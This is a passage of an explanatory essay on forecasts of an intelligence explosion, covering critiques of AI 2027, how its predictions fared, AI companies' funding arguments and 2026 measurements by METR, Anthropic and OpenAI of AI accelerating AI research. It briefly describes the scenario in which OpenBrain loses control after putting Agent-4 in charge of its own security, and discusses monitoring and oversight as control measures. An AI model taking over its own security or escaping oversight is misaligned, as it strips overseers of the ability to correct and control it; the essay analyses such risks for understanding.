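The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most influential case against such scenarios in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and to take decades to do so.

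They distinguish new AI methods from useful products, and products from widespread use, which usually comes much later. Factories took nearly forty years to get large gains from electric power, because they had to change their layouts and how they organised workers. Where mistakes can kill people, regulators and customers slow adoption further. AI also has to learn much of what it needs from the real world. Makers of self-driving cars had to collect experience on public roads, and they couldn't have sped this up much without endangering people.

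Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that loss of control follows from an AI's ability. They argue that people will not give an AI power over anything important until it has proved reliable in less important jobs, and that companies can limit what it's allowed to do, monitor it and keep people in charge of the final decisions. On this view, OpenBrain loses control because of an avoidable decision to put Agent-4 in charge of its own security.

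The usual reply is that the intelligence explosion in *AI 2027* happens inside one company, OpenBrain, so it doesn't depend on hospitals or factories adopting AI. OpenBrain's staff are keen to use their own product, can install a new version overnight and have no regulator to satisfy. Adoption inside such a company can be very fast, as it was at Anthropic. OpenBrain also has a strong reason to take risks, because a more careful company would fall behind.

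The reply seems right about research at an AI company. It's less convincing about the final step to superintelligence, because an AI can't learn everything about medicine or war from experiments on its own chips. It also shows that competition makes it tempting for companies to hand over their security, but not that they must.

The two groups later found they agreed on more than the titles of their papers suggest. In a joint article in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and others agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it came soon. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

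### How the dates have held up

Aschenbrenner expected AI to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. The AI systems that produced hundreds of new mathematical results in 2026 do outpace many graduates in mathematics, but AI agents still fail at some work that most graduates would find easy.

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its authors to grade. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later, and in December 2025 they pushed their forecasts further past 2027. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than their original model had, largely because they had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point.

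In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

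| Prediction in *AI 2027* | The authors' later assessment |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a well-known coding test by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| AI begins to automate coding in early 2026 | Very accurate |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | About seven months |
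| The leading company can keep out major criminal hackers by mid-2026 | Probably not, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was secure against current AI agents |

One of the two misses in 2026, the lack of a Chinese merger, makes the close race that stops OpenBrain from pausing look less likely. But the other, weaker security, makes the theft of a model more likely, which would bring the rivals closer together.

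On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their minds again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

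All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Simple extrapolations put the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, so the forecast doesn't depend entirely on a model that had just failed. But several of these methods use data from Anthropic, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. These forecasts can move by years in a single revision, so they are too imprecise for planning around a particular month.

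Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected to the next step, from automated AI research to superintelligence. He largely endorsed METR's findings but pointed out that they concern only how quickly AI is taking over AI research. Many people with longer timelines already accept that this could happen soon. They doubt that an AI that is superhuman at AI research will quickly become superhuman at everything else, because it may lack data from other fields, and a speed-up at Anthropic is no evidence about whether it will. If they're right, *AI 2027* could be nearly correct about when AI takes over AI research and still be years too early about superintelligence.

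## Self-improvement as a reason to raise money, 2019 to 2025

The companies that might start an intelligence explosion had to raise billions of dollars long before anyone could test forecasts like these. At first they said they needed the money mainly to pay for computing. By 2025 some executives were discussing self-improving AI and enormous spending plans on the same day, though they usually gave other reasons for the spending.

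### OpenAI's need for billions

In March 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory with no commercial products, set up OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money while the non-profit kept control. OpenAI (2019) reasoned that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, so it would need "billions of dollars" for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. OpenAI did not mention AI improving itself in the announcement.

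It contained very little about customers either. OpenAI hoped to create safe AGI first and then work out how to earn a return. In exchange for this risk, the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit.

A cap that high matters only if the company becomes extraordinarily valuable. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed its investors and staff. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2025 that capping profits had made sense when it seemed that a single AGI project might dominate. An intelligence explosion could make one project dominant, but so could an ordinary AGI that did most jobs cheaply and that nobody else knew how to build.

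In 2019, OpenAI warned that AGI might cause "rapid change", with examples that included machines pursuing badly specified goals. It presented this as a danger rather than a reason to invest. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. In *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, Vanian (2019) called that sum "merely petty cash" compared with what the laboratory needed.

### Anthropic's pitch in 2023

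Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and the news site TechCrunch obtained the company's pitch deck in April 2023. According to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), Anthropic wanted to raise $5 billion over two years and enter a dozen major industries. It planned to spend $1 billion of that on "Claude-next", a model meant to be ten times as powerful as any then available. The funding round itself was for $300 million, and Anthropic had raised half of it when it wrote the deck.

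Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It gave no reason in that sentence. It may have expected the best models to help build even better ones. But it also wrote that such models could begin to "automate large portions of the economy", and the revenue from that could let a company outspend its rivals. "Anyone" may have meant newcomers rather than OpenAI.

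The deck described the planned model as a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". Anthropic probably meant something more modest than the recursive self-improvement the phrase suggests. AIwire connects it with constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, then training it on the results. The method replaces some of the people who would otherwise rate answers, but it doesn't require the model to invent a better way of training or design its successor.

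### Why a small lead might be worth so much

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied a clearer version of this reasoning to countries instead of companies. He argued that because AI can eventually help make smarter AI, the United States and its allies might be able to turn a temporary lead over China into a durable one.

The same lead in time gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a six-month lead amounts to about a threefold advantage. If it grows a thousandfold a year, the advantage is about 32-fold.

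The follower still reaches every level six months after the leader, so compounding doesn't make a lead permanent by itself. To make it permanent, the leader has to use those six months for something such as winning over customers or buying up the supply of chips. A 32-fold advantage would make that much easier.

Spending heavily and losing money for years can be rational if the leader can keep its lead. For example, if an extra $10 billion raises a company's chance of finishing first by five percentage points, and first place is worth $1 trillion more than second, the extra spending is worth $50 billion on average. If rivals soon catch up and first place is worth only $100 billion more, the spending is worth $5 billion on average, half of what the company spent.

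This can work even if investors think an explosion is unlikely. In the example, if there is a one-in-five chance of the trillion-dollar prize and investors otherwise get the smaller one, the $10 billion is worth about $14 billion.

But every company can make the same calculation. If they all spend the extra $10 billion, nobody's chance of winning improves and each is $10 billion poorer. So the argument for spending is much stronger for one company deciding alone than for an investor who owns shares in all of them.

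### How quickly the gains leak

The argument depends on rivals being unable to quickly copy what the leader learns. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of given ability was falling about fourfold a year. Leading companies often found ideas that cut the cost by a factor of 1.2, sometimes 2 and very occasionally 10. At that rate, a secret that halves the cost is worth six months of progress, and one that cuts it tenfold is worth about 20 months, but only until rivals learn it.

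The evidence in Amodei's own essay suggests that rivals learn quite quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released V3, which cost a good deal less and, he thought, came close to American models seven to ten months older. In September 2024 OpenAI had introduced o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and by the following January DeepSeek had R1, which Amodei considered essentially a replication of o1. He also expected American companies to adopt DeepSeek's efficiency improvements soon, if they hadn't already found them. When Kokotajlo's team later graded *AI 2027*, they put the best Chinese models about seven months behind.

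Amodei answered the R1 example by arguing that training models to reason was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so several companies could afford to do it well. He expected this to change as the cost rose into the billions. He wrote that AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would need millions of chips, which a rival might be unable to afford even if it knew exactly how to build such a system.

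This is a reasonable answer, but it makes chips and money the main barrier, not self-improvement. Amodei also expected several American companies to have enough chips. If he was right, the United States could therefore gain a lasting lead over China without Anthropic gaining the lasting lead over OpenAI or Google that the 2023 pitch seemed to promise investors. He was arguing for restrictions on chip exports, so he didn't need to show that a single company could stay ahead.

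Leaks might matter less once AI does most of the research, because fewer people would know the secrets and be able to take them to a competitor. Being seven months behind would also be much worse than it is now. If capabilities grew a thousandfold a year, a company that far behind would be 56 times less capable. Past leaks are good evidence against a lasting lead while people still do most of the research, but weaker evidence once AI does.

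### Stargate, and two kinds of feedback

On 21 January 2025 Altman appeared at the White House with President Trump and the heads of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the cloud company Oracle. They announced Stargate, a new company that would build data centres for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) stated that Stargate "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately.

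OpenAI's reasons were mostly political. It promised hundreds of thousands of American jobs, American leadership in AI and stronger national security. Trump, quoted in Just Security, promised more than 100,000 jobs "almost immediately". OpenAI also said AGI would benefit humanity and mentioned products in passing, but it didn't mention self-improvement. Goldman (2025) said the data centres were meant to power the sharp rise in AI use that the companies expected.

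Altman was much more direct about self-improvement in his blog post *The Gentle Singularity* that June. He called the use of AI to speed up AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", while noting that no AI was rewriting its own code autonomously. He wondered what would happen if researchers could do a decade's work in a year, or a month.

He described a separate loop, in which the economic value of AI pays for more data centres, and only that loop needs paying customers.

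### Zuckerberg's "glimpses"

On 30 July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opened his public letter *Personal Superintelligence* by claiming that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He wrote that the improvement was "slow for now, but undeniable" and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He gave no examples or measurements, so nobody outside Meta could tell whether he meant a model doing research or a program making Meta's existing systems slightly more efficient.

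Most of the letter was about customers. Zuckerberg wanted everyone to have a personal superintelligence that would help them reach their goals and be better friends, probably through devices such as glasses.

Meta published its quarterly results the same day. It expected capital expenditure of $66 billion to $72 billion in 2025, according to AdNews' *Mark Zuckerberg reports ‘glimpses’ of AI systems improving themselves* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Meta's finance chief expected similarly large growth in 2026, to meet the needs of "our AI efforts & business operations". Neither reason depends on AI improving itself. Meta had also just earned $18.3 billion in net income, so it could pay for much of this spending from its existing business and had less need than OpenAI to attract new investors.

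Zuckerberg tied the spending to superintelligence more explicitly when he spoke to investors in October. He told them that some people expected superintelligence within a few years and others in five, seven or more. He thought Meta should "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for "the most optimistic cases", according to Meta's transcript (2025). If superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the extra computing power to speed up its core business, as AllMind's *Q3 2025 Meta Platforms Inc Earnings Call* (2025) records.

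This is close to the argument for buying an early lead, but it also covers the case where the bet fails. The fallback matters because chips lose value. Altman assumed a five-year life for data-centre equipment when he discussed OpenAI's plans that month. If superintelligence took seven years, the chips Meta bought in 2025 would probably be obsolete before it arrived, and Meta would have to justify nearly all of their cost by their use in Facebook and Instagram.

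### OpenAI's $1.4 trillion

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) presented its research goals and spending plans together. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a goal of having AI "research interns" that could meaningfully speed up the company's researchers by September 2026, and "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He warned that the dates might be quite wrong, and Altman added that OpenAI had missed goals "miserably" before.

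Altman then said OpenAI had committed to just over 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, at a total cost of about $1.4 trillion over "the next many years". A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nine days later he gave the period as eight years, according to techpartner.news' *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout* (2025). He also hoped OpenAI could eventually add a gigawatt every week, but stressed that it had not committed to this.

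| Plan | Capacity | Cost per gigawatt | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, January 2025 | 10 gigawatts over 4 years | $50 billion | $125 billion |
| OpenAI's commitments, autumn 2025 | 30 gigawatts over 8 years | About $47 billion | $175 billion |
| Altman's longer-term hope | 1 gigawatt a week | $20 billion | About $1 trillion |

The rows may not cover exactly the same costs, because Stargate's figure was planned investment and Altman called the later one a "total financial obligation". Stargate's capacity figure comes from Seetharaman (2025), *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale*. Seetharaman noted that Altman didn't explain how the cost of a gigawatt would fall so far.

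Altman said he was comfortable with OpenAI spending $1.4 trillion because of the revenue growth it expected and its ability to raise capital. He didn't quite claim that the money was for building an automated researcher. He brought up Pachocki's goals when he turned to spending beyond that amount. If the research succeeded and people wanted the resulting services, he said, OpenAI would need "much more than this".

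A viewer asked what revenue would support the commitments. Altman answered that OpenAI would eventually need hundreds of billions of dollars a year from businesses, consumers and new devices, and he treated any income from AI's scientific discoveries as extra. In reply to a different question, about working with rival laboratories, he suggested that the world might want to study the subject carefully together before entering "a recursive self-improvement phase". In this presentation, self-improvement was a research goal and a safety concern, and the money for the commitments was to come from customers.

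OpenAI's spending commitments far exceeded its income. Fortune (2025) reported that when the investor Brad Gerstner asked how a company with a reported $13 billion in annual revenue could commit to $1.4 trillion, Altman replied that revenue was "well more" than that. OpenAI expected to end the year with annualised revenue (its latest rate projected over a full year) of more than $20 billion. Its commitments averaged almost nine times that amount a year.

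Altman defended the timing in a post on 6 November. He argued that data centres take years to build and that having too little computing power was a bigger and more likely risk for OpenAI than having too much. According to CIOL (2025), his evidence was that OpenAI already had to limit how much customers used its products and delay new features. This is good evidence of a shortage in 2025 but much weaker support for an eight-year commitment, since demand would have to keep growing for most of that time.

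In 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the research-intern goal on time. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. A system could meet that definition without speeding up research much, though the speedup was the part of Pachocki's original goal that mattered most for self-improvement.

### An investor who acted on the forecast

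Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that AGI was plausible by 2027, and he later invested on that basis. According to Goldman (2026), his essay *Situational Awareness* became the investment thesis of a hedge fund of the same name, which was managing more than $1.5 billion by March 2026. He had no professional investing experience. The fund's backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. According to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*, the fund returned 47% in the first half of 2025, when the American stock market rose 6%.

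Aschenbrenner put almost all of his net worth into the fund, according to Hedgeweek, which makes him a better example of an investor acting on the forecast than an executive who spends shareholders' money. But he also gains when other people adopt his view and buy the same stocks.

The fund mostly invested in businesses that supply the companies building AI models, rather than in those companies themselves. These suppliers included electricity generators and cryptocurrency miners, whose sites already have the power connections that data centres need. This avoids the problem of leaks, because a power company can sell to whichever laboratory is ahead. The fund can also do well without an intelligence explosion, because suppliers get paid whether a data centre runs automated researchers or answers customers' questions. The 47% return is therefore evidence of a construction boom, not of self-improvement.

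Even if AGI arrives in 2027, as Aschenbrenner forecast, his fund could lose its investors' money before then. The fund "nearly blew up" in late July 2026, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026).

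## How much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026

By 2026, estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research could be based partly on company data. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures from their own records, and Anthropic let METR examine data that outsiders normally never see. METR used that data to estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Some of the companies' figures are much larger, but they measure things such as lines of code, which can grow much faster than the models improve.

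### How long a task AI can finish

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon might itself finish a 12-hour task in 20 minutes.

| Model | Date | Time horizon, as quoted by Anthropic |
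|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Early 2025 | About 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Anthropic estimated that the time horizon of AI models across the field was doubling about every four months, down from every seven. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised set of tasks, similarly estimated growth of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The trend is less clear for a single company. The horizon grew 22-fold in the year from Opus 3 to Sonnet 3.7 but only eightfold from Sonnet 3.7 to the model a year later, so someone who looked only at those three models would conclude that progress had slowed.

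Time horizons can also grow faster for reasons other than AI doing research. Companies can get quick gains by moving compute into a promising method, but they can't keep increasing its share forever. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets.

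METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can usually check, but real work often has neither. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to check whether AI can fix real bugs in open-source software. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR found that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that passed these tests.

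The measure is also nearing its limit. Mythos Preview was already near the top of what METR could measure without new tasks, and timing people on tasks that take weeks is slow and expensive. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

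### Eight times as much code

Time horizons are measured in tests, so they don't show how much a model helps the company that built it. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, uses the company's own records to measure that. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic thinks 80% is probably too low, because its records miss some of Claude's work and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining code.

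In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark call the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. An AI might use 300 lines where a person would have used 100.

AI also makes it worthwhile to do jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But if Anthropic would never have spent four years of an engineer's time on these fixes, they were worth less to it than that.

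Even useful code is only one ingredient of research. In a common economic formula, a 1% increase in an ingredient raises output by a fixed fraction of 1%. If that fraction is a third for code, eight times as much code doubles a researcher's output; if it is a tenth, output rises by only 23%. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argued from standard economic assumptions that coding agents alone were probably making each Anthropic researcher more than twice as productive. This seems plausible, but doubling researchers' productivity may not make a company's models improve twice as fast, because the researchers have to share the same chips.

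### Carrying out research and steering it

Anthropic gives every new model the same small research problem, which is to make code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The improvement between models is impressive, but Anthropic could not expect a 52-fold speed-up in its real training runs. The result depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic's engineers have presumably removed much of the obvious waste from the code they use every day. The task also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can time every attempt.

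Anthropic tested Claude's research judgement using records of its researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

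The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But the comparisons used moments when a researcher was about to go wrong, so almost any other suggestion had a good chance of winning. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of those. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would win 42% overall.

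This second test also makes it less likely that the judge preferred suggestions because they came from other copies of Claude. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore decent evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. But with only 129 moments, chance could shift each figure by eight or nine percentage points. The test also covers small decisions within a project, which are much easier to study than the choice of project.

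### What staff believed, and the 2025 trial

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its researchers how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic suspected that the true figure was somewhat lower.

METR's 2025 trial is a good reason for that suspicion. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI.

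The programmers used tools from early 2025, which were far weaker than Mythos Preview, so the trial is poor evidence of how much AI helps today. It is better evidence that self-reports can be unreliable, because the programmers had just finished the work and were still wrong about whether AI had made it faster or slower.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discussed data from a larger follow-up experiment with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but both results were also consistent with no effect. The true gains were probably larger, because many programmers kept tasks they didn't want to do without AI out of the experiment, and AI likely helped most with those tasks. Better AI will make this problem worse, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

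METR had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, where Anthropic argued that AI automating research posed very little risk of a catastrophe. In its review, METR found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people rarely answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

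By October, Anthropic staff were reporting much larger gains. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, the company might gain only modestly. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the researcher is only about 1.8 times faster overall.

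### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure the effect on the models themselves. It was published on 5 November, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR depends on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although the companies give it free use of their models.

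Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half people working full time. METR neither asked for nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

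#### How METR measured the speed-up

METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier pace, the last year's progress would have taken about two years.

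METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it, so it could include models that the public never saw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that including these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The newer internal models also make it less plausible that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Someone who knew only about the public models could argue that it had, because Mythos Preview was an exceptionally big step. *Over eight months of progress in two* pointed out that Anthropic seemed to have made at least half a year's normal progress in two months.

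Still, the estimate of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before October 2025 could also make the later progress look more dramatic than it was.

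Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. More frequent releases alone can also look like faster progress in comparisons over time, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tried to correct for this.

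METR therefore relied on more than this index for its overall conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Most but not all of the team agreed with this conclusion. A figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised them.

#### How much of it came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, a point Lorica (2026) also emphasised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. AI was one of several remaining possible causes. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

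METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, though it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast if the causes multiply, or 1.8 times if they add up. The 80% is a judgement rather than an experimental result, and an experiment would be difficult because Anthropic is unlikely to make half its researchers stop using Claude for several months.

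One researcher recalled in an interview that programming a single idea could take up to two days, so people skipped some experiments. With AI's help they now try far more, though they still have to choose which ideas to pursue. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, although staff described "signs of life".

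The result was higher than many specialists had expected. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial speedup, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

#### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said these details could help other developers move faster. That is believable, because a list of what is slowing down the leading company would be useful to its rivals.

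But it means the public has to trust METR's judgement about the most important evidence. METR said this was far from ideal. It could at least say where the redactions mattered, and it kept control of its conclusions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

METR depends on companies' goodwill for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and other research, before METR had reached any conclusion. These are reasons to want a government, or another body with a legal right to the data, to repeat the work, though they don't suggest that the estimate is wrong.

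### The dispute over a factor of two

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explained that Anthropic was comparing its actual pace with the pace it would have managed without AI.

METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that an overall speed-up of more than twofold was plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

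METR seems right about this. Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate, but nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell a speedup of 1.97 from one of 2. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on its assumptions. Readers of the public version could easily have thought Anthropic knew the speedup was below two, when the company privately considered two or more plausible.

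The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes thresholds for how much AI speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy as meaning that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

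A company can cross a warning threshold while the present risk is still low, since a warning is supposed to come before the danger. But when the measurement is this uncertain, the company has to give the warning before it is sure it has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic waits for clear proof that its research has doubled in speed, it may cross the threshold months before it says so.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

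### OpenAI's uneven results

OpenAI's figures cover the use of AI agents in more detail, but they come from the company's own analysis. In its September 2026 report, OpenAI calculated that agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the staff. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and in November OpenAI put the figure at $2,400. Some researchers used as much as $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

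These numbers show that researchers find agents useful enough to run a lot of them, but they don't measure how much research the agents get done, because eight hours spent on a bad idea still count as a day's work. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since the company's records began in January 2025. But its supply of compute had grown considerably, so some of the increase would probably have happened without agents.

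OpenAI estimated that in October 2026, AI agents working without help completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

How much an AI agent helps a researcher depends on how long it takes to explain a task and check the result. Suppose explaining and checking take half an hour for a three-hour task, and the researcher has to do the whole task by hand whenever the agent fails.

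| Success rate | OpenAI's result it matches | Researcher's average time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | Two-to-four-hour tasks in March | 2 hours 49 minutes | 1.07 |
| 46% | Two-to-four-hour tasks in October | 2 hours 7 minutes | 1.4 |
| 79% | Monitoring training runs | 1 hour 8 minutes | 2.7 |
| 25% | Code for running finished models | 2 hours 45 minutes | 1.09 |

In this example, agents were barely worth using in March and clearly worth using by October. Doubling the success rate can therefore matter more than it sounds. But by Amdahl's law, the low success rate on code for running models limits how much a whole project can speed up.

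The success rates also have weaknesses. Researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. In its September analysis, OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and left out cases where the outcome was unclear. In May, Anthropic had reported a 76% success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. This doesn't show that its agents were better than OpenAI's, because Anthropic grouped tasks by how open-ended they were, while OpenAI grouped them by how long they would take a person.

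In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people still stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI expected its overall progress to speed up less than its measures of coding and experiments, because people would spend more of their time on whatever AI did worst.

Some evidence of change inside OpenAI doesn't depend on productivity estimates. Agents had become good at fixing broken experiments, and fewer researchers were asking colleagues for help with these problems. One team stopped holding its help sessions for them. Agents were doing more of every kind of research work than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output.

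## Whether the speed-up could sustain itself in 2026

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. A feedback loop can double the pace of progress and still be too weak to keep accelerating it, so the estimate doesn't mean that an intelligence explosion has begun.

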